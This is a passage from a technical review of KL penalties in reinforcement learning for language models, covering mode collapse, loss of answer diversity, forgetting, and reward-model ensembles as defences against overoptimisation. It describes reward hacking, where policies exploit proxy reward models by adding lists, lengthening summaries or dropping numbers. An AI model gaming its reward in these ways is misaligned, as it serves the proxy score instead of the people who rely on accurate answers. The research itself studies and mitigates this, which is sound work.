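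The experiments by Li and colleagues also leave the role of KL direction unclear. Pass@k fell under reverse KL, but it also fell with no KL term, so reverse KL cannot be the only cause. On tasks unlike the training data, however, reverse KL did worse than no penalty, which the formula for the optimum does not explain.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes the opposite claim, that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, so does the optimal policy. But that probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.02, response D has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³ under reverse KL, so in practice it would never be sampled. The same would happen to a good response with a low enough score.

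### Majority and minority preferences

Slocum and colleagues apply the formula to people who disagree. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers one response and the rest prefer the other. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly assigns scores such that exp(r) is proportional to the share preferring each response. Substituting this into π\* gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

where p(y) is the share that prefers y. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises popular support to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. This table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's response when the reference model favours neither.

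| Share preferring the response | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0.1, the optimal policy therefore almost never expresses an opinion held by a fifth of the population. Even if the reference model favoured the minority's response by 1,000 to 1, the optimal policy would still give the majority's response about 1,000 times as often as the minority's.

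The argument extends to more than two options if people's choices follow the standard Plackett–Luce ranking model. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four options equal probability, the policy would recommend the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

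Less variety can also mean fewer solved problems. In another of their examples, 60% of preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. At β = 0.1, the policy would use coordinates in fewer than 2% of its attempts. If a problem can only be solved with coordinates, the policy would use them at least once in eight attempts about 13% of the time, compared with 98% for a policy that kept the 60/40 split.

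Their example of two synonyms is less convincing. They argue that the policy would choose one word nearly all the time even if annotators had no strong preference. If annotators are evenly split, the formula leaves the reference model's odds unchanged. If they are split 51/49, one word dominates only when β is about 0.01 or smaller.

Amplifying the majority is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If 80% of annotators identify the better answer and 20% make a mistake, a policy that reproduced the 80/20 split would be wrong a fifth of the time. The formula does not distinguish mistakes from minority opinions, so developers cannot determine from the preference data alone how much amplification they want.

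Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term, but its presence is not what overrides the minority. The penalty can be split into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[ log π_ref(y) ]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, so the first part rewards variety, while the second rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. With neither part, the optimal policy would give the majority's response every time. At the usual values of β, the entropy part is too small compared with the reward. Raising β would strengthen it but also tie the policy more closely to the reference model, so Slocum and colleagues give entropy a separate weight.

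### Without the penalty

With β set to zero, the objective is just the average reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, so the loss of diversity is a separate problem from reward hacking. Exact ties are rare because reward models give almost every response a slightly different score, so the best policy usually produces only one response.

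In RLVR, every correct answer gets the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that any distribution over the correct answers is therefore optimal. A policy that always gives the same correct answer gets the same reward as one that gives all of them equally often.

Removing the penalty is therefore different from making it very small. As β approaches zero, the optimum in the example still keeps A and B at a ratio of 4 to 3, but at zero every ratio between them is equally optimal. If one response is strictly best, a very small penalty and no penalty give nearly the same policy. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generation, notes that the optimal policy in this case shrinks towards the single best output as β approaches zero.

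When the objective does not choose between equally good answers, the training process does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified policy that adjusts the probability of each outcome directly. As it follows the gradient of the average reward, the odds of outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

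where a is an outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. At the start of the example, the average reward is 0.88, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.12. The log-odds of A over B grow at a rate of 0.12 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.012, although the two are equally good. As A's lead widens, the difference in probability that drives the growth also widens.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the odds diverge exponentially. The exponential rate is doubtful when rewards are 0 or 1, because the advantage of a correct answer then equals the share of answers that are still wrong. As accuracy improves, this advantage shrinks towards zero and the drift slows.

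Sampling reduces diversity further. An algorithm such as GRPO learns only from the responses it samples, so a solution that appears more often in a batch receives more reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues show that a solution with a probability well below 1/K, where K is the number of samples per prompt, almost never appears, so it has little chance to recover. With 16 samples, a solution with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of batches. When they trained a toy policy that began with equal probabilities for its three correct outputs, chance differences between batches grew until one arbitrary output dominated.

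Something similar happens in language models. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of problem with three algorithms, and PCMD fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. In the worst case, training reduced that number to 22. Because all correct answers earned the same reward, the objective did not require this loss at any value of β.

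A small KL penalty opposes this drift only weakly. Suppose the odds of A over B have doubled from 4:3 to 8:3. The penalty then lowers A's reward relative to B's by β log 2, which is 0.0007 points at β = 0.001. Sampling noise can easily outweigh this, so a policy may collapse even though the optimum of its objective is diverse.

That may have happened when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned the same reward, and the KL coefficients in the main runs ranged from 0.001 to 0.03. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. In most of them it was 1, which was already more likely under the starting model, but in the others it was evidently 2. The objective alone cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, because its optimum never favours the answer that is less likely under the reference model.

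## What happens when the KL penalty is strengthened, weakened or removed

In most experiments, a model trained without a KL penalty ends up with fewer kinds of correct answer, even when its accuracy improves. A strong penalty can prevent that loss, but on some tasks it also prevents most of the learning. In one careful study, however, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty hardly damaged the model's earlier abilities. Any alternative has to beat these results, though most of them come from small models and tasks with checkable answers.

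### Diversity under an ordinary penalty

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared 7-billion-parameter models that had only supervised fine-tuning with ones further trained using PPO against a reward model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. For summarisation, they trained the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and used a KL penalty with β = 0.05 to keep the policy close to the fine-tuned model. For instruction following, they used models that another team had already trained in much the same way.

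To measure per-prompt diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. To measure across-prompt diversity, they compared single responses to different prompts. They counted distinct n-grams, with a correction for length, and compared sentence embeddings. They also used a network that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and counted contradictions as a sign of variety.

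GPT-4 rated the PPO models' answers higher than the fine-tuned models' answers, including on unfamiliar material such as news articles. But the PPO models' responses to any one prompt were much less varied. The loss of variety across prompts was smaller, and only some measures detected it.

An ordinary KL penalty therefore did not preserve the reference model's diversity. Kirk and colleagues also measured the reference model, so we know that its outputs were diverse before reinforcement learning. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty slowed the loss or contributed to it, because they compared penalised training with no reinforcement learning at all. They also chose β to balance performance against overoptimisation, and a value that does this well may be far too small to protect diversity. At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response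 over another by e²⁰, or about 485 million, for each point of difference in reward.

Some of the narrowing also comes from maximizing the reward itself, since a reward model rarely scores two responses equally and training favors the higher-scoring one. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem because all correct answers can receive the same reward.

### Training without the penalty

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a task of this kind, in which a model must find a route through a network of one-way links. The model receives a start and a target and writes out the points on the way. Any valid route earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. They trained the model with the basic policy gradient method, from which PPO and GRPO both derive.

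One of their theorems concerns a model that already makes only valid moves. Without a KL penalty, each update leaves the model's choices among those moves, on average, at least as unevenly spread as before. Diversity can therefore keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%.

To see why, suppose that two moves are valid and the model gives each a probability of 50%. It samples one and earns the reward, and with a deliberately large learning rate of 1, the update raises that move's probability to 73%. Both moves were equally likely to be sampled and earn the same reward, so the changes to their logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) cancel on average. But the split becomes less even whichever move the model samples.

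The general argument uses the same quantity as the theorem, the KL divergence from an even spread over n valid moves to the policy:

D = log Σ exp(f_k) − (1/n) Σ f_k − log n

where f_k is the logit of move k. D is a convex function of the logits, which means that random changes averaging zero can raise its expected value but never lower it. The noise in sampling is enough to reduce diversity, without any move having had a head start.

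This result applies only partly to GRPO. The policy gradient in the theorem gives every valid route a full point, even when all the sampled routes are valid. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a group in which every answer is correct produces no update. The narrowing should therefore stop once a model is always right, although by then it may have little variety left.

Wang and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find routes between pairs of points in a random network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, its accuracy on the training pairs reached 100% and stayed there, but the number of different valid routes among 100 samples for the same pair kept falling until the model wrote only one route per pair. Higher accuracy tends to raise this count, so the fall is good evidence that the model lost diversity. Accuracy on new pairs improved at first, but continued training made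 it worse as the diversity disappeared.

Language models trained on less artificial tasks behave similarly. d'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench, their benchmark of problems with several correct solutions. PCMD fell in 14 of 15 comparisons for Qwen2.5-3B in their main training runs. Those runs apparently had no KL penalty, since their published settings list no KL term and a penalty appears only in a separate experiment.

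In the worst case, the number of problems solved in more than one way fell from 73 to 22, out of 128. This happened on a Python task under Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their spread. In each problem, the model is given four numbers and must write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each, other than 1 and the number itself. Each correct combination of divisors counts as a different solution, so a problem with the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93 has 32 solutions.

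Smaller models lost more diversity. d'Aliberti and colleagues counted how many further solutions a model found in eight attempts, beyond its first correct one. Averaged over the five tasks, training with GRPO or Dr. GRPO cut this number by 98–99% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 42–72% in models with 1 billion and 3 billion. On the Python task, the smallest model wrote almost eight different texts in eight attempts before training, but after Dr. GRPO training it wrote the same text eight times for every problem, in all five runs.

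### How one correct solution wins

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to a feedback loop, in which the model samples a slightly more common solution more often and so reinforces it more. In their simplified model, which has no KL penalty, the solution that starts out most likely eventually takes all the probability.

They also show why the losing solutions rarely recover. The average size of the training signal on a solution's logit is at most 2Bπ(1 − π), where π is the solution's probability and B is the largest advantage a response can have. With B = 1, the limit is 0.18 for a solution the model gives 10% of the time, and 0.002 for one it gives 0.1% of the time.

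Extra training and extra sampling did not break the loop. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, average PCMD over the five tasks was 0.004 after the standard Dr. GRPO run. Training for 12 passes over the data instead of 8 raised it to 0.013, and drawing 24 responses per problem instead of 16 raised it to 0.008. d'Aliberti and colleagues then varied the trained models' sampling temperature between 0.5 and 2. PCMD never exceeded 0.021 on any task where they could measure it, so the sampling settings alone did not explain the missing solutions.

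Narrowing can also stop a model from learning. GRPO and its variants compare the rewards of responses to the same problem, so a problem provides no learning signal if its responses are all correct or all wrong. In the small model's Python runs, only 1.5% of groups contained both correct and incorrect answers. Training for 12 passes instead of 8 lowered pass@8 from 0.338 to 0.182.

One run used MaxRL, an algorithm that gives correct answers more weight when they are scarce, to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve equations. The model's pass@8 rose from 0.227 to 0.365 and then fell to zero, and none of its 4,096 final responses was correct. A program checked every answer exactly, so ordinary reward hacking is unlikely to explain the drop. Although the evidence is a single run, it is a clear case of capability loss on the task the model was being trained for.

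The effect is milder on ordinary mathematics benchmarks. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the share of problems a model could solve in at least one of 32 attempts. Dr. GRPO training lowered this share on four of six benchmarks and raised it slightly on the other two. The largest fall was on AMC23, a set of competition problems, from 87.5% to 76.7%. These benchmarks check only the final answer, so the drop means that the model no longer solved some problems within 32 attempts, not just that it had fewer ways of solving them.

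### Strengthening the penalty

Wang and colleagues also worked out where training settles when the penalty is on. For each possible next move k, either the policy's probability is zero or

π(k) ∝ π_ref(k) · exp( p(k)/β )

where p(k) is the chance that a route continuing through k will turn out valid. Apart from the zero case, this is the formula for the optimal policy applied to one move at a time.

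The model learns only from routes that it samples. If it never makes a certain valid move, neither the reward nor the penalty acts on that move, and training can converge on a policy that leaves it out. A model's probabilities never reach exactly zero, but an extremely rare move is sampled so seldom that the reward and penalty have almost no effect on it. Adding the penalty after diversity has collapsed may therefore restore little of what was lost.

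The formula also shows how much the harm from a penalty depends on the reference model. This table gives the probability of the valid move after training, assuming that one kind of move always leads to a valid route and the alternatives never do.

| Reference model's probability of the valid move | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
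| 1% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |

At β = 0.2, the penalty barely reduces the policy's accuracy if the reference model is right half the time, but if the reference model is right only 1% of the time, the policy still fails in 40% of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest this explains why published findings on the KL penalty seem to conflict. The penalty preserves diversity and helps the policy on new problems when the reference model is capable, but mainly holds back learning when the reference model is weak.

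The experiments agreed with the theory. Strengthening the penalty increased the number of different routes the final model could write but lowered its accuracy on the training pairs. On new pairs, the penalty reduced the damage from overtraining but limited how much the model could improve.

d'Aliberti and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr. GRPO at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3, using the initial policy as the reference model. Averaged over the three tasks on which they could measure the initial diversity, a larger β kept more diversity but lowered pass@8.

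The average hides large differences between tasks. In PantryPlan, the model must choose a combination from six ingredients that meets limits on weight, energy and nutrients, and each problem has about 18 valid combinations. In MathIR, the model must produce a sequence of operations that solves an equation. The pass@8 figures without a penalty are averages of only two runs.

| | PantryPlan | MathIR |
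|---|---|---|
| PCMD without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PCMD at β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.099 |
| pass@8 without a penalty | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| pass@8 at β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.207 |

On PantryPlan, the starting model had a PCMD of 0.91, so the strong penalty kept essentially all of the model's diversity, as the formula predicts when correct answers earn equal rewards. On this task, an old and simple method was therefore enough to avoid the collapse that occurred without a penalty.

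The anchored model's higher pass@8 on PantryPlan does not mean that it was right more often. If each attempt has about a 20% chance of being right, eight varied attempts can include a correct answer on 82.5% of problems. A model that repeats the same answer does no better with eight attempts than with one, so the other model's pass@8 of 0.53 could come from answers that are right 53% of the time. Someone who can check several answers would prefer the anchored model, but the other might be better for someone who needs a single answer.

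On MathIR, the same β more than halved pass@8 and preserved little diversity. The drop in pass@8 could be due to a weak reference model. At β = 0.3, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are at most e^(1/0.3) ≈ 28 times the reference model's. A reference model that is right once in 1,000 attempts could therefore reach only 2.7% accuracy, or a pass@8 of about 0.20, while one that is right 10% of the time could reach 76% accuracy. On diversity, d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that an anchored policy can keep only the variety its reference model already has.

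No single β therefore suited both tasks. On graph colouring, none of the tested values matched the mix of accuracy and diversity achieved by training repeatedly on stored solutions. The sweep covers one small model with exact rewards, so it does not show how strong a penalty must be to restrain a policy that exploits a faulty reward model.

### Drift and forgetting

A model's diversity on a task is separate from the abilities it had before training on that task. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested those earlier abilities after training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty and rewarded only success on the task.

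In a comparison of dozens of models trained with different settings, reinforcement learning left scores on six unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy on the new task lowered them substantially. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage after mathematics training, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp fall in the benchmark scores. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern when it was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers.

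Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. Because this required many complete training runs, they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and clothing, then trained it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the task had many perfect solutions. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measurement explained in a quadratic fit.

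| Change between the original and the trained model | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance (another measure of the gap between two distributions) | 0.80 |
| Change in the weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, better of two measures | 0.55 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting equally well for both training methods. The fit was weaker for the language models, with an R² of 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attributed to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Measuring forward KL requires only prompts from the new task, so a developer can track it during training without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

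This correlation could have another cause, so they also changed the drift directly. In the digit task, they calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL from the original model, then used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence that the size of the drift matters more than the training method, although it comes from the small classifier, not a language model.

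Shenfeld and colleagues tested two possible reasons why reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised fine-tuning: the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. A study by Lai and colleagues, published at about the same time, had attributed the smaller drift to learning from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four algorithms on the chemistry task, covering every combination of the two features. The algorithms that used the model's own answers drifted less and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong ones. A model already assigns fairly high probability to the answers it generates, so learning from them changes it only gradually.

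### Two theories that disagree about diversity

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under some simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with rewards of 0 and 1 leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting model in reverse KL. If the policy can take any form, this is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct answers scaled up proportionally. Two correct solutions whose probabilities began in a ratio of 4 to 3 would keep that ratio, even without a KL penalty.

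That contradicts the analysis by d'Aliberti and colleagues, in which the more common solution ends up with all the probability. The two theories model the learning step differently. Shenfeld and colleagues treat it as a complete refit, in which the policy discards its wrong answers, scales up all the correct ones by the same factor, and then moves as close to that target as it can. d'Aliberti and colleagues follow small gradient steps on the logits, which boost the more common solution more. Training in practice takes small steps, and the falls in PCMD support the second description.

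The experiments on forgetting can be right even if the theorem predicts diversity poorly, because a model may keep its general knowledge while losing all but one way of colouring a graph. But forgetting and loss of diversity may also be connected, because forward KL is very sensitive to solutions that disappear. If a model goes from an even split between two solutions to 99 to 1, its reverse KL is 0.64 nats and its forward KL is 1.61. At 99.99 to 0.01, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL reaches 3.91. If forward KL also predicts forgetting for this kind of drift, a collapse in diversity should come with some loss of other abilities. Testing that would require measuring both diversity and forgetting in the same models.

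### What low forgetting means for dropping the anchor

*RL's Razor* found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning did. This doesn't show that the penalty is unnecessary, because the comparison didn't include reinforcement learning with a penalty, which might have preserved even more. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that their models forgot little because they drifted little, which is a reason for caution about replacing the anchor. Ensembles, reward shaping and similar safeguards are attractive mainly because they promise to make larger drift safe, but making the reward more reliable does not by itself protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

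It is uncertain how much a policy's drift will damage its performance on other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why drift on one task damages others, and they did not test the largest models or algorithms that learn from responses generated by older versions of the policy. Their language-model rewards depended on success at a task, whereas a reward model can keep giving higher scores to longer or more heavily formatted answers and so may push a policy much further from its starting point. A policy that drifts far only in style might also forget less than the fitted curve predicts.

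Many recent recipes for reasoning models nevertheless have no KL term, as Lambert observes. The evidence suggests several reasons why a developer might omit it. A program that checks answers usually leaves the model less to exploit than a reward model does. The penalty can also block learning on problems that the reference model rarely solves, which may be the ones the developer most wants the new model to learn. Finally, the penalty adds computation and memory use, because training must evaluate a second model on every response. Storing that model would have taken between 1 and 6.2 gigabytes for the small models in the ModeBench experiments, and larger models need correspondingly more.

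The case for keeping the KL penalty is strongest when the reference model is already capable, its outputs are varied, and users will sample several answers. PantryPlan met these conditions, and the strong anchor did better on PCMD and pass@8. A developer who judged the same runs by single-answer accuracy might have seen no benefit from the strong anchor.

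## Reward-model ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

Separately trained reward models are unlikely to make all the same mistakes, so a response that an ensemble's members score very differently may be a reward hack. If a cautious combination of their scores removes most hacks, developers could use a weaker KL penalty and let the policy drift further from the reference model. Ensembles have raised quality at larger drift in several experiments, but they miss errors that all their members share. The combined score also does not reward the policy for varying its answers.

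### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k that k reward models give to one response:

Mean: R = (1/k) Σ rᵢ

Minimum: R = min rᵢ

Variance penalty: R = mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)²

The coefficient λ sets how much disagreement costs. The policy trains on R just as it would on a single reward model's score.

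Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same prompt. A is an ordinary good answer, B is a hack that one model scores far too high, and C is a good but unusual answer that the models score somewhat differently.

| | A (ordinary) | B (hack) | C (unusual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 6, 1, 0.5 | 2.6, 2.0, 1.6 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
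| Variance | 0.007 | 6.17 | 0.17 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.05 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | −0.58 | 1.98 |

B has the highest mean, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. A has the highest minimum. With the variance penalty, C ranks first only when λ is between about 0.07 and 0.41. Below that range B, the hack, ranks first, and above it A, the ordinary answer, does, though its lead is narrow at λ = 0.5.

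Reward models may disagree about an answer because it has a flaw that only some of them penalize, or because their training data contained few answers like it. Variance alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so pessimism about uncertain rewards can remove unusual good answers along with hacks.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the same λ penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the mean. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by subtracting the standard deviation instead, which doubles along with the mean.

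Eisenstein and colleagues also point out that taking the minimum or the median is a problem because pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. One reward model could score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the other models do and still fit the data equally well. The minimum would then almost always be that model's score, and the ensemble would act like a single model. They prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

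### How much of the KL penalty an ensemble replaced

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion and the proxy reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same 46,000 prompts. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

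"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" first tested ensembles with best-of-n sampling, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold reward never declined when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalizing variance, but it did decline with the mean when labels were noisy. This was a mild test, because even choosing the best of 12,500 responses produces a KL divergence of only about 8.4 nats from the starting model.

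Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance, and the gold reward held up when Coste and colleagues extended training from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, preventing overoptimisation required β = 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

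The ensemble thus provided most, but not all, of the KL penalty's benefit to quality. The final policies trained with the variance penalty scored higher under the gold model than those trained on single reward models in 60% of comparisons with clean labels and 63% with noisy ones.

Measurements of disagreement support the proposed explanation. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew by about 2.5 times when the policy trained on their mean, but by about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean evidently produced responses that some of the reward models overrated.

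Coste and colleagues also published sample answers, including some to a question asking for the closest airport to Seattle. A policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly wrote that the airport was "a major hub". The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves less, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles away. It is about 14 miles from the city centre. These are individual examples, but they illustrate that a more robust score does not necessarily make answers accurate.

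Coste and colleagues did not measure output diversity, which the weaker KL penalty would probably reduce. If the combined scores of two good responses differ by 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 1.6 at β = 0.2 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

### Errors that every reward model shares

An ensemble can only detect an error if its members disagree about it. Suppose a fourth answer, D, is a hack that the three reward models score 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. It beats A, B and C under every rule in the table, and the variance penalty hardly lowers its score.

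Eisenstein and colleagues studied how often this happens with reward models trained on human preferences. They thought reward models built from the same pretrained network would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The models of each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text they were trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, while a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same run.

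The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test comparisons, but they differed much more when choosing the best of 16 summaries. Two models from different pretraining runs chose the same summary for 39–45% of prompts, depending on their size, compared with 57–70% for two models from the same run. Training a policy on one of the reward models increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

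Eisenstein and colleagues then trained summarisation policies with PPO at several values of β. This table gives the average score from a larger reward model, which they used only for evaluation. The ensembles are pretrain ensembles that use the median score.

| β | Single model, 220 million parameters | Ensemble, 220 million each | Single model, 770 million parameters | Ensemble, 770 million each |
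|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.35 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 1.51 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.87 | 1.43 | 2.01 |

At β = 0.5, the ensemble made almost no difference because the KL penalty kept the policy close to the reference model. Its advantage grew as the penalty weakened. With 770-million-parameter reward models, lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the score under a single model but raised it under the ensemble, so the ensemble let the policy drift further without losing quality. With the smallest ensemble, the score still fell, but by less than with a single model. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the score was still rising at β = 0.01 in both cases, reaching 1.73 with a single model and 2.43 with the ensemble.

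The evaluation model was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those comparisons, to judge the policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 still rated the policies trained with ensembles higher, but its ratings showed more reward hacking than the evaluation model's did, with win rates falling at large KL distances.

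Whether the ensemble used a cautious rule, such as the minimum, or the mean mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the mean of a pretrain ensemble won 90.0% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model's summaries, and the minimum won 88.3%. The mean of a fine-tune ensemble won 87.3%, and a single reward model won 85.3%. Cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with the smallest reward models, so they may be most useful when individual scores are unreliable.

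Eisenstein and colleagues also found several hacks that their ensembles did not prevent:

- After training for helpful dialogue, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

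The same changes appeared when the policy trained on the individual reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close decisions about familiar kinds of response, but that far from the training data, all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same way. An ensemble is therefore least reliable when the policy has drifted far from the reference model, which is when developers would need it most if they dropped the KL penalty.

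We can't tell from the increase in lists whether output diversity fell. A policy that uses lists for half its answers has a more even mix of formats than one that uses them for 8%, although its answers could be more alike in other ways. The finding is evidence of reward hacking. Measuring diversity would have required comparing the content of the answers as well as their format.

### Cheaper ensembles

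An ensemble of five reward models needs about five times the memory and computation of one. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with three linear heads that share a single language-model backbone, which accounts for nearly all of the memory and computation. Each head turns the backbone's output into a score, and the policy receives the lowest of the three. At two bytes per parameter, three separate reward models of 1.3 billion parameters each take up 7.8 gigabytes, while one backbone with three heads takes up about 2.6.

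The researchers compared ordinary PPO, a full ensemble of three reward models and the three-head model, averaging three runs of each. Under ordinary PPO, the gold reward rose and then fell. The three-head model reduced this overoptimisation and reached a gold reward similar to that of the full ensemble. It also needed only one pass over the preference data, whereas they trained each member of the full ensemble for three passes.

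The three heads use the same features, so a mistake in the backbone can affect all of them. A multi-head model might therefore miss even more shared errors than separate networks do, but this experiment was not a strong test of that. The full ensemble also started from one pretrained model, an arrangement that Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker, and it may have been too small. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they understood earlier work to have found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four.

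A compromise is to share the backbone but give each member its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights inside the network. According to the literature review in *UMM-RM*, an earlier comparison found that ensembles of these adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. Ahmed and colleagues kept a KL constraint in their PPO objective, so they tested an ensemble combined with an anchor, as Coste and colleagues did in their experiments with the small penalty.

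### Keeping to responses the reward model knows

Disagreement is an indirect sign that a response is unfamiliar. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) test for unfamiliarity directly by training the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its own training data. For any partial response s, the model estimates the probability b(a | s) that the next token would be a if the response came from that data. A token counts as supported if this probability is above 0.0001.

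PPO already trains a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward a partial response will eventually earn. Dai and colleagues change the target it learns from:

V(s followed by a) = the usual estimate, if b(a | s) > 0.0001; −15 otherwise

Because −15 is lower than any value the policy could otherwise get, training steers it away from unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the best policy that uses only supported tokens is still the best under the changed values.

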